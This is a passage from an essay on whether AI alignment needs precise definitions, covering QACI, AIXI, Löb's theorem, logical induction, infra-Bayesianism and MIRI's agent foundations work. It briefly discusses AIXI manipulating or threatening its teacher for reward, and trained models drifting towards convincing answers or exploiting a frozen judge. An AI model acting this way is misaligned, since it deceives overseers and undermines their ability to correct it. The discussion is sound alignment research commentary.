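Abram Demski, who worked on the theory of agents at MIRI, leaned towards thinking that rationality is like fitness, but still wanted a theory of it, as a biologist should want the theory of evolution. Others gave examples of people building on inexact ideas. Advice based on management theory seems to make companies more productive, and computers tolerate the failure of some transistors because designers allowed for it. Shah answered that management theory is directly about companies, so only one level separates the theory from a company. He also thought that any argument for safety must rest on assumptions about the system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory several levels away would not make anyone confident in those assumptions. This is again the problem of bridging assumptions.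 His objection leaves room for theory about trained networks themselves, which he was more hopeful about.

Ngo now accepts something very close to the view he criticised, but the argument continues. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares the study of agents to the theory of computation, which people could work out without experiments once they had some experience of computing. Alan Turing published his definition of computation in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. A commenter objected that computation may be a one-off, and that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. The commenter also asked why anybody should trust a theory of agents that has nothing to say about humans or present AI models, since both are available for experiments. Another participant listed ideas that came mainly from thinking,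 including information theory and Einstein's account of simultaneity, and added that most experiments are forgotten too. Nobody counted the failures on either side, so the exchange doesn't show how often the approach works. However often it does, it is reasonable to ask for a test on humans and present models.

### What happened when other fields defined their terms

Cryptographers once considered an encryption scheme secure if an attacker couldn't recover the message. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a stricter definition. Roughly, seeing the encrypted message should barely help an attacker work out anything about its contents. An equivalent definition uses a game in which the attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them, picked at random, and guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can guess right noticeably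 more than half the time.

This definition turned a vague worry about leaked information into something people could design for. The definition rules out any public-key scheme that always encrypts a message to the same text, however hard the scheme is to reverse, because anyone can encrypt, so an attacker can encrypt both candidates and compare the results with the encrypted message. A secure scheme therefore has to use randomness. Goldwasser and Micali designed one and proved that breaking it would require solving a problem in number theory that mathematicians believe is hard.

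The definition was still incomplete. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), the mathematicians Koblitz and Menezes found that some proofs of security agreed with common sense, but that there were good reasons to reject the conclusions of others. They argued that the theorem-and-proof style has limited relevance to the subject and often produces misleading papers. Their *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011) reported surprising uncertainty about which definitions are right and found that even elegant ones leave out many types of attack. Their later overview, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, has a chapter on inadequate definitions that includes the padding used in SSL/TLS, which protects web traffic. Padding is filler that brings a message up to a fixed length, and a server's reaction to bad padding can reveal information, as error messages did in the attack on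 RSA.

Cryptographers responded to such attacks with stronger definitions, for example by letting the attacker in the game request decryptions of other messages. So the core of the concept could be defined exactly, but cryptographers learned what else the definition had to cover partly from attacks. Researchers who think that alignment allows only one critical try can't count on learning this way. Cryptographers also had something easier to define, because the attacker's guess in their game is either right or wrong. Nobody has found an equally clear event that shows an agent has the wrong goal.

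Privacy seems at first even less suited to mathematics than secrecy. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published a definition, now called differential privacy, that limits how much any one person's data can affect what a study publishes. A randomised procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two sets of data *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results,

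P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

The number ε sets the strength of the protection, and smaller is stronger.

Randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s, meets this definition. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have evaded tax. Each person privately tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. An evader therefore says yes with probability 3/4, and anyone else with probability 1/4. Neither answer is more than 3 times as likely from one group as from the other, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1. If you thought there was a 20 per cent chance that your neighbour had evaded tax, hearing a yes should raise it to only 43 per cent. The researcher can still estimate the overall rate. If a share *p* of people have evaded tax, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + *p*/2, so 3,500 yes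 answers from 10,000 people imply that *p* is about 20 per cent, give or take 2 percentage points.

Differential privacy covers only part of what people mean by privacy. If a study shows that smokers get more cancer, an insurer might charge a known smoker more, whether or not that smoker took part. The definition allows this. It also leaves the choice of ε to judgment. At ε = 10 the ratio can be as high as 22,000, which satisfies the definition but may protect nobody. A comparable definition for alignment might limit one kind of harm, such as how far an AI can influence a particular decision, without claiming to capture good behaviour. But nobody knows how to calculate the equivalent probabilities for a large network acting in the world, whereas anyone can calculate them for two coin tosses.

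Attempts to define fairness precisely revealed a conflict between definitions. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported on a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people as high-risk much more often than white people. The tool's makers replied that a high rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both sides had a sensible definition of fairness, but researchers soon proved that the two definitions are usually incompatible.

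| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high-risk and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Rated high-risk and do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders rated high-risk | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 20% | 5% |

The tool treats the groups equally by two measures, but a person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk in group A as in group B. To raise this error rate in group B to group A's 20 per cent, the tool would have to rate 16 people who won't reoffend as high-risk instead of 4. Then only half of the people rated high-risk in group B would reoffend, compared with 80 per cent in group A. The three measures can't all be equal while the groups reoffend at different rates, unless the tool gives no high-risk ratings to non-reoffenders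 or none to reoffenders.

Definitions of honesty can conflict in a similar way. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 40 per cent, and knows that a listener halves every forecast, thinking forecasters exaggerate. If honesty means saying what you believe, she should say 40 per cent, which leaves him believing 20. If it means giving people accurate beliefs, she should say 80. She could explain the problem to him, but she may not have time, and he may not believe her. Formal definitions show that the two demands conflict, but someone still has to choose between them. The fairness measures in the table only count outcomes. Honesty is harder to define in one respect, because it depends on what the speaker believes, and there is no agreed way to say what a network believes.

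Steam engines are the usual example of success without definitions. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. Theorists of agency hope to find a result like Carnot's. In its modern form, Carnot's result is that no engine working between a hot temperature *T*₁ and a cold temperature *T*₂, measured from absolute zero, can turn more than 1 − *T*₂/*T*₁ of its heat into work. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, the limit is about 19 per cent. With steam at 180 °C, it is about 33 per cent. The limit holds for every engine, whatever its design or working fluid, so these messy machines were all subject to an exact law.

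But no one in 1712 could have said what that core was. Carnot found it by idealising machines that already worked, and builders had begun to use hotter, high-pressure steam before he explained why it should help. If alignment is similar, the right definitions may come from studying trained systems, and may come late. Defenders of theory accept this history but deny that trial and error was the only way to build engines. People could also recover from a burst boiler, whereas they might not recover from a failure of alignment.

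### Writing the goal as a formula

Human values may be the hardest concept to define. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with values, most of which don't define values. They rely instead on preferences, which in practice can be records of which of two answers someone chose. According to the review, this can reduce complex ideas with a cultural background to binary choices.

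In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious target, *coherent extrapolated volition*. Roughly, an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. This allows for people being wrong about what they want, and lets their values change over time. But it doesn't include a procedure for working out what they would want. For example, it doesn't specify which facts people should learn first, or what to do if the order changes their conclusions. Yudkowsky came to regard it as a target for a fully autonomous superintelligence, and probably not one to attempt first.

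The research organisation Orthogonal wants to replace such descriptions with a goal "fully made of math". It argues that if a goal refers to human concepts inside an AI's model of the world, those concepts may break or change shape as the AI learns. Its best candidate is QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". The formula contains no list of values. It asks what a particular person would have answered if somebody had asked them a different question. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, build it up in roughly these steps:

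1. Before launching the AI, a user's computer generates a large file of random data, called the question. In one version of the plan it is a gigabyte long. The user then spends some time thinking and saves another file, the answer. The random data serves as an address, since nothing else in the universe is likely to contain the same file.
2. The formula considers many possible universes. Each is a run of a universal quantum computer, a mathematical machine that can carry out any quantum algorithm, including one that reproduces our physics.
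3. Within each universe, the formula looks for the question file. It uses pairs of programs, one that separates a state of the world into the file and everything else, and one that puts them back together. Simpler and faster programs count for more. Two further files, which might include a copy of Wikipedia and the AI's own code, help to pick out our world.
4. The formula replaces the file with another of the same length, such as a request for a good way to score actions. This gives a world in which the user received that request.
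5. It follows that world forward until the user saves an answer, which must carry a digital signature as a check that it is the real one.
6. It reads the answer as mathematics, which should produce a score for every action the AI could take. It then combines the scores from all the universes and possible locations of the files.

If the scores are simply averaged, the last step amounts to

*Score*(*a*) = Σ *w*ₕ · *s*ₕ(*a*),

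where *a* is an action, *h* is a hypothesis about the universe and the files, *w*ₕ is its weight and *s*ₕ is the scoring function that the user's answer gives under it. Leake and Persson have not settled on averaging, and suggest that a bargaining rule might be better at preventing one scoring function from threatening another.

The imagined user can work on ethics in stages, because an answer can include a further use of the formula that passes written progress to another imagined copy, as many times as necessary. QACI might carry out something like coherent extrapolated volition this way, and *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists posts on that connection. The AI doesn't have to run the whole calculation either. *The formal goal is a pointer* argues that a formal goal needs only to point firmly at people's values, since a sufficiently capable AI will form a good model of them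 anyway. Orthogonal even considers a goal of maximising diamonds harder to define, because it would need an account of diamonds that remains valid after any discovery in physics, whereas QACI only has to locate data connected to a person.

Much of this remains unfinished. Leake and Persson assume that a suitable signature function exists, which they can compute but a superintelligence can't. The formula may also locate the wrong files. Suppose the hypothesis that describes our world has a weight of 0.6, and under it a cautious action scores 0.9 and a drastic one 0.1. A rival hypothesis, in which a hostile party has planted a copy of the question, has a weight of 0.4, and under it the cautious action scores 0 and the drastic one 1. The cautious action wins by 0.54 to 0.46. If the weights were equal, the drastic one would win by 0.55 to 0.45. So the choice of action can depend on details of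 how the formula weighs universes, and nobody can check those details by experiment.

Critics have raised more ordinary problems. An imagined user might die in an accident partway through a long chain of answers, or somebody in an imagined world might build a dangerous AI that writes its own answer. The AI might also do serious damage before it works out what the formula implies it should do. Nobody knows how to build an AI that pursues a formula like this. Orthogonal doesn't expect its plan to work in most possible futures, and perhaps not even in a tenth of them.

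Even with a perfect formula, the result would depend on the person it points to. In the discussion of *All we need is a pointer*, one participant thought it unsafe to assume that an AI will correctly handle philosophical questions that people are still researching. Another was 60 per cent confident that Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, would reach nearly the same values if they were rational enough. If that's wrong, the choice of person matters a great deal. QACI specifies precisely where to look for values, but it doesn't establish whether the chosen person would come up with good ones.

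### Pointing to the goal in words

The rival view is that developers don't need a formula, because language models have already learned the relevant concepts from text. Similarly, a network can learn to recognise cats in photographs from examples, even though no one has written down a rule that identifies them. MIRI used this example in its own research agenda to argue that an AI might learn human intentions that nobody could program directly.

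Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claims that a large part of this has now happened. In an earlier example of Yudkowsky's, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true when an explosion throws her out. Yudkowsky used it to argue that a safe wish would have to include everything else the person cares about. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Barnett wrote, generally understood what people meant by such requests and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett therefore expected that people would soon be able to describe an outcome to a model, ask whether it was good, and use the reply as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as an ordinary person's judgment. The complexity of human values would then be a reason for developers to let a system learn them, but not evidence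 that alignment is hard.

This is a strong argument against the claim that an AI can't tell what people mean until somebody defines it. The method also resembles QACI because both point to values without stating them. QACI does so by locating a person at a computer in the physical world, while this method uses words to point to whatever a network learned from text. Words are far easier to use, and people can check the answers today.

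The first reply is that an AI can represent a value without pursuing it, just as a fraudster can understand honesty very well. Yudkowsky says he never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people, and that the hard part was always to make it care. Barnett accepts that GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares, but argues that MIRI used to present the specification of values as a second difficulty, which now looks smaller. This seems fair, but the difficulty of making an AI care remains. A formula wouldn't remove it either, since QACI also needs an AI that pursues the goal it is given.

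The two sides also mean different things by "human values". Barnett means the judgments that ordinary people make when asked. His critics often mean something like extrapolated volition, the conclusions people would reach after much more thought. You can get the first by asking GPT-4 or a neighbour. The second may require new moral ideas, which could be as hard to come up with as new scientific ones. Barnett answers that an AI with a limited task, such as curing a disease without harmful side effects, needs only the ordinary judgments. One of Ngo's critics made the related point that an AI's goals need be only as exact as people's own, because if there is no fact about whether people prefer one outcome to another, it doesn't matter which of them the AI prefers. That helps with vague cases, but not with cases where the judgment is clear to anyone who understands the plan and the plan is too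 complicated for people to understand.

Training can also change what the words refer to. Suppose developers reward a model for honest answers, and raters can check 95 per cent of them. In those cases, the answers that convince raters are the true ones. In the other 5 per cent, the raters prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance. So whenever the true answer and the convincing one differ, the rewards favour the convincing one. After enough reinforcement learning, the model might still call itself honest but mean something slightly different by the word. Orthogonal's objection to goals that rely on an AI's own concepts applies here, although Orthogonal had much larger changes in mind.

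Developers could instead keep a frozen copy of the original model as the judge, so that its concept of honesty doesn't change. But the new model may then learn to exploit the frozen judge's errors, as Goodhart's law predicts. If developers update the judge as well, its concept can drift too. For cases that people can judge, developers can check for drift by comparing the old and new versions' verdicts with careful human ones. For plans that no person understands, a disagreement between the two versions would show that something had changed, but not which version was right, and agreement could mean that both had made the same mistake.

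## Attempts to define a reasoning agent

A precise goal has no effect unless an agent pursues it, so theorists have also tried to define the agent, including how it should form beliefs, make plans and judge its own reasoning. Many of them start from AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, and try to repair its faults.

### AIXI

AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole rule on one line:

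*a*ₖ = argmax(*a*ₖ) Σ(*o*ₖ*r*ₖ) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*o*ₘ*r*ₘ) [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] · Σ(*q*) 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

Here *k* is the current cycle, *m* is the last one, and *a*, *o* and *r* are actions, observations and rewards. The round brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. The last Σ covers every program *q*, each representing a possible world, that would output exactly those observations and rewards when given the actions. A program ℓ(*q*) bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler worlds count for more. The alternating max and Σ describe how AIXI plans through cycle *m*. At each step, AIXI averages over what the world might do next and assumes that AIXI itself will then choose the best action.

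Suppose that only two programs still fit everything AIXI has observed, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the shorter program has a probability of 80 per cent. One cycle remains, and AIXI can pull one of two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right, and the right lever gives a reward of 3 if the longer one is right. Otherwise, each lever gives nothing. The left lever has an expected reward of 0.8 and the right lever 0.6, so AIXI pulls the left one. If more cycles remained, the result would also eliminate one of the programs, which is how AIXI learns.

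Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, learns very quickly. If a predictor that already knew the true probabilities would make *E* errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most *E* plus an amount that grows like √*E*, as Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of AIXI*. Hutter also describes a scaled-down version of AIXI that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper limit of intelligence, which it measures as average reward over all computable environments, weighted towards simpler ones. No agent can beat AIXI by this measure, because AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises it.

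Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its rule. Leike and Hutter asked whether a computer could at least approach it. They argue that an ideal agent is useless as a guide to practical research unless it is "limit computable", meaning that some program keeps revising its guess and eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has done so. With an unlimited future, AIXI as Hutter usually defines it fails this test, partly because no program can always recognise an exact tie between two actions, and partly because the standard formula assumes the agent survives forever. To get a version that passes, Leike and Hutter changed the formula and accepted actions very slightly worse than the best.

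That version is still far beyond any real computer. Hutter's more practical proposal, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, limits AIXI to programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per cycle. The work in each cycle then grows roughly as *t* · 2^*l*. If *l* is 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, 2^*l* is more than 10³⁰.

AIXI's choices also depend on the programming language that determines the lengths. In another language, the first world in the example might take 12 bits and the second 10. The right lever would then have an expected reward of 2.4 and the left one 0.2. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI stick to any computable pattern of behaviour for as long as it expects a small amount of reward from doing so. Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*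 that changing the language usually has a limited effect on the quantities in this branch of mathematics, but that the effect on the intelligence measure has no such limit.

Even a perfect AIXI would not be aligned. It maximises a reward signal, and Hutter expects it might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He thought mathematicians could eventually work out whether it would be friendly, but said such questions were mostly unexplored.

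### An agent inside its world

Every world that AIXI considers receives its actions and returns observations, but doesn't contain AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running the player. A real AI, however, runs on a computer that is part of its world. In the standard example, AIXI can predict that its camera will go dark if an anvil falls on its computer, but none of its hypotheses describes the end of its own calculations.

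Demski and Scott Garrabrant, his colleague at MIRI, named this subject *embedded agency* in 2018 and divided it into four problems. An embedded agent has to evaluate actions that it won't take, even though it could in principle predict its own choice. It has to model a world larger than itself. It has to build or become other agents that it can trust. And it has to keep its own parts from working against the whole.

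The most direct repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions with the same method that it uses for everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI and prove that it can fail in an almost trivial world, where each observation copies the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next observation will be a copy, because its predictions must also account for the actions, and no computable rule generates these sequences. But joint AIXI might never choose such actions. Wyeth and Hutter also show that a standard rescaling of the probabilities fixes the problem in every world without randomness. It is not known whether the rescaling also works in worlds with randomness.

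AIXI has a related problem with other agents. It considers only computable hypotheses, and a second AIXI is uncomputable, so neither can correctly model the other. Ordinary agents can have a similar problem. If Alice and Bob each try to predict the other by simulation, neither ever finishes.

Researchers at MIRI avoided this problem with *reflective oracles*. Such an oracle answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold in the question. For example, a program might query the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is exactly the threshold, so the random answer is allowed.

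Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is excellent and perhaps underappreciated, partly because a program can approximate a reflective oracle in the limit. But the agents still need unlimited computation. Kosoy adds that many different reflective oracles exist and that the method works only if all the agents use the same one, as if somebody had designed them together. An AI can't assume this about people. Researchers are still working on such repairs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for instance, extends Hutter's framework to an agent that is part of the world it predicts.

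### Trusting a successor

An AI that improves itself, or writes a better AI, has to judge whether the new system will be safe. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that this judgment is difficult for an agent that relies on proof. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let *T* be a consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic, and therefore also statements about its own proofs. Löb's theorem states that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", then *T* proves *P*. In other words, *T* can prove that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can already prove the statement. When *P* is "0 = 1", this is Gödel's result that *T* can't prove its own consistency.

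Löb's proof uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". Suppose *T* proves *L*. *T* can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves *L*, and from these it proves *P*. This argument can be carried out within *T*, so *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *P*". We assumed that *T* also proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*". Together these give "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*", which is equivalent to *L*. So *T* proves *L*, and therefore, by the first argument, it proves *P*.

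A hypothetical agent A acts only after proving in *T* that the action is safe. A is deciding whether to switch on a successor, B, which follows the same rule and also uses *T*.

1. A reads B's code and proves that B will take an action only if *T* proves the action safe.
2. To approve B, A has to prove that whatever B does will be safe.
3. The obvious way to get there is to prove "if *T* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe" for every action B might take.
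4. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this about an action only if *T* already proves that the action is safe.
5. A would therefore need a proof of safety for each of B's possible actions in advance, including the harmful ones.

B is useful only if it can work out things that A hasn't, so A can't approve B on these grounds.

One partial solution is for the successor to use a weaker system. If agent A's system includes an axiom that its successor B's system is sound, A can trust B's proofs. But each later successor also needs a weaker system than the one before, so an agent that starts with 100 levels of trust can approve at most 100 generations.

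Too much trust causes a different problem. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button, but the day doesn't matter. If it trusts its successors completely, it can reason every day that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so no version ever presses it.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can consistently hold beliefs about its own probabilities if those beliefs don't have to be perfectly accurate. If it gives a statement a probability of 70 per cent, it can be certain that this probability lies between 69.9 and 70.1 per cent, but not that it is exactly 70. However, their system is not computable.

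Löb's theorem can also help agents to trust each other. Suppose two programs can read each other's code and must each cooperate or defect, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. This circularity does not cause a deadlock, because both programs can prove "if there is a proof that we both cooperate, then we both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof that they both cooperate, and given enough time, both programs find it and cooperate. A program that always defects gains nothing, because no program can prove that it will cooperate.

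The obstacle from Löb's theorem applies only to agents that demand proof that their successors will do well. People hire successors without such proof, and AI developers rely on tests and review when they let models write code for later models. The theorem rules out the simplest way to be certain that these practices will work, but it doesn't imply that they will fail.

### Logical induction

Probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts. It requires a perfectly rational agent to give every theorem a probability of 1, even if the proof would take a trillion years to find. But you might reasonably say there is a 10 per cent chance that the trillionth decimal digit of π is a 7, even though the digit is not random and you could in principle calculate it. An AI that reasons about its own code faces this kind of uncertainty all the time.

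In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI treated assigning probabilities to mathematical statements as a problem about markets. Each statement has a share that pays 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day *n* is the probability the system gives the statement that day. A slow but reliable process publishes new theorems every day, and traders look at the prices and decide what to buy and sell.

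A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, when its shares are valued under every outcome that the published theorems still allow. The system is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if the time its calculations take grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

This condition has many consequences, because some trader could exploit any lasting mistake in the prices. Suppose a statement and its negation both cost 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and must pay out exactly $1, whichever turns out to be true. If gaps like this kept appearing, the trader's profits would grow without limit. So the sum of the two prices must approach $1 over time.

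Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists, and that every logical inductor has properties such as these:

- Each price converges, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. Theorems end at 1, disprovable statements end at 0, and statements that the axioms can't settle end in between.
- If an efficient program generates a list of theorems, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1, even if the proofs take far longer than *n* days to find.
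- If the digits of π look random to every efficient trader, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.
- The system comes to believe that its axioms produce no contradiction in any proof up to a given length, even if that length grows enormously from day to day.
- It comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, if it supposes that tomorrow's price for a statement will be at least 90 cents, it values the share at 90 cents or more today.

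The last two properties provide part of what Löb's theorem rules out for an agent that relies on proof. But they concern beliefs, and an agent also needs reasons to trust its successor's goals and actions.

The algorithm gives each possible trader a limited budget, adds up their buy and sell orders, and searches for prices at which the traders together can make almost no profit. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, but the algorithm finds them by trying combinations of prices. With only 100 statements and prices in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰⁰ combinations, so nobody can run the algorithm at a useful size.

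The guarantees also apply only in the long run, and a faster algorithm wouldn't change that. You could replace the prices for the first million days with random numbers and still have a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a limited time. The theory describes what good reasoning eventually achieves, but a developer needs to know whether a particular system reasons well now.

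### Infra-Bayesianism

AIXI can assume that the true world is on its list of hypotheses, at least if that world is computable, but a real agent can't, because the world is far more complicated than any model that fits inside the agent. Learning theorists call this *nonrealizability*. It is one of the main problems in Kosoy's programme, and in 2020 she and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesianism, a theory designed to deal with it.

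In this theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which may leave open anything the agent doesn't know how to model. The agent chooses the action with the best worst case:

*a*\* = argmax(*a*) min(*P* ∈ *C*) E_P[*U*(*a*)],

where *C* is the set of distributions and E_P[*U*(*a*)] is the expected utility of action *a* under the distribution *P*. Economists had studied this rule since the 1980s.

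Suppose a gamble pays 10 with some probability *p* and otherwise nothing, while a safe option always pays 4. The agent knows only that *p* is between 0.3 and 0.8.

| | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.55 | *p* = 0.8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 3 | 5.5 | 8 | 3 |
| Safe option | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An ordinary Bayesian whose best estimate of *p* was 0.55 would take the gamble. An infra-Bayesian agent takes the safe option and gets at least 4 whatever *p* is, even if *p* changes from day to day in ways it could never predict. If the agent learns that *p* is at least 0.5, the worst case for the gamble rises to 5, and it switches to the gamble.

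Partial hypotheses can describe the copying world that caused trouble for joint AIXI. The agent can adopt the hypothesis "each observation copies the last action, and the actions could be anything". This hypothesis doesn't predict the actions, so the actions can't make its predictions about the observations worse.

The important question for a theory of learning is whether the agent eventually does as well as it could have if it had known from the start which hypothesis was true. Theorists measure the total shortfall, called *regret*. If the true hypothesis guarantees 4 per round, an agent that averages 3.5 over 100 rounds has a regret of 50. If regret grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, it reaches 5,000 after a million rounds, an average of only 0.005 per round.

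In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy proved bounds of this general kind for hypotheses that are sets of distributions. In each round, an adversary may pick any distribution in the set, based on everything that has happened so far. They identified which collections of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows as a power of the number of rounds, with an exponent below 1. They also gave specific bounds for two fairly simple kinds of problem, one of which has a finite number of separately listed states. The agent's hypotheses no longer have to include a complete description of the true world, as long as one of them is a partial description that fits it.

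Appel and Kosoy did not address how much computation their methods need. A more serious limitation for alignment is that such guarantees usually depend on being able to recover from mistakes. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes two possible worlds. In one, action A leads permanently to a good state and action B permanently to a bad one; in the other, the outcomes are swapped. No agent can find out which world it is in without risking the permanently bad state, so no algorithm has low regret in both. She calls such situations traps. People want a theory of alignment largely because failure may be permanent, but the standard learning theorems exclude that case.

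Kosoy gives another example in which no action has permanent effects but learning is still very slow. An agent gets a reward only after typing a password of *n* binary digits. The world is simple to describe and the agent can easily reach every state, yet a 20-digit password takes about half a million attempts on average to find. Simplicity therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn a world quickly, and theorists need some other way to identify the worlds where it can.

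Kosoy's programme has further gaps. AIXI's goals concern only what it observes, whereas people care about things they may never see, such as how many others suffer from malaria. A theory of alignment also has to identify the goals of agents that are far from ideal, including people. A naive method fails because one can explain any behaviour as pursuing the goal of behaving exactly that way. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she was fairly optimistic about finding a solution, though not about finding it in time, and that most of the work remained.

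### What outsiders and MIRI made of it

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a major funder, published his assessment of MIRI's research on ideal reasoning. He put the chance that it would apply to advanced AI at roughly 25 per cent. He put the chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned systems lower, at about 20 per cent, because few AI researchers supported the work. He then reduced this to about 10 per cent because other methods might make the research unnecessary.

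Dewey doubted the value of a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning, mainly because he could find no case in which anyone had used one to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. AIXI, one such description, had been available for years, and two accomplished researchers had told him that it inspired them, but he knew of no practical application. He expected advanced systems to be even harder to describe this way if they resembled the machine learning of the time. Open Philanthropy had also asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risk. Dewey preferred to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

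He did not treat a lack of support as conclusive. He thought MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He also wanted to fund some of the work on ideal reasoning, because hardly anyone else would do it and a 10 per cent chance was worth having. Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine learning researcher had written a very favourable review of logical induction.

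Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test of whether theory is useful, since it mostly combined ideas the field already had. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. He said MIRI didn't expect an AI to need a proof of safety before anyone could run it. He worried more that developers would see their system was misaligned and have no idea how to fix it, because of a choice they had made years earlier. He compared this to the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length. The decision seemed minor, but it was still causing security holes decades later.

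The systems that became powerful after 2017 were neural networks trained largely on human text, with further training on human judgements. That is closer to what Dewey expected than to anything in the theory of ideal agents. It doesn't settle whether such training will also produce aligned systems at much higher levels of ability, as he bet it would.

By its own account, MIRI concentrated on this theory from 2013, focused mainly on more engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020, and then turned to policy and communication. It also reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected and made them more pessimistic. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with its agent foundations team. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, doubted that its work would produce significant results in the time left. The leadership had considered giving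 the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

MIRI did not claim that the theory was mistaken. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* called for governments to halt frontier AI development for "long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward", and this kind of research might well be part of that path. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking personally said the team had been an excellent investment at the time. The change was abrupt for the researchers, however. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that he had been out of work for over a month and had spent much of the year on the decision and on applying for grants and jobs.

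Several of these researchers are now working together again. In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of neural networks, founded a non-profit called Sequent, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461*. It has since been renamed Resolution, and its new agent foundations team consists of Jeremy Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they are working on how minds form concepts, when an agent should trust another, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen doesn't expect the work to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and thinks it is more important to delay the race towards it.

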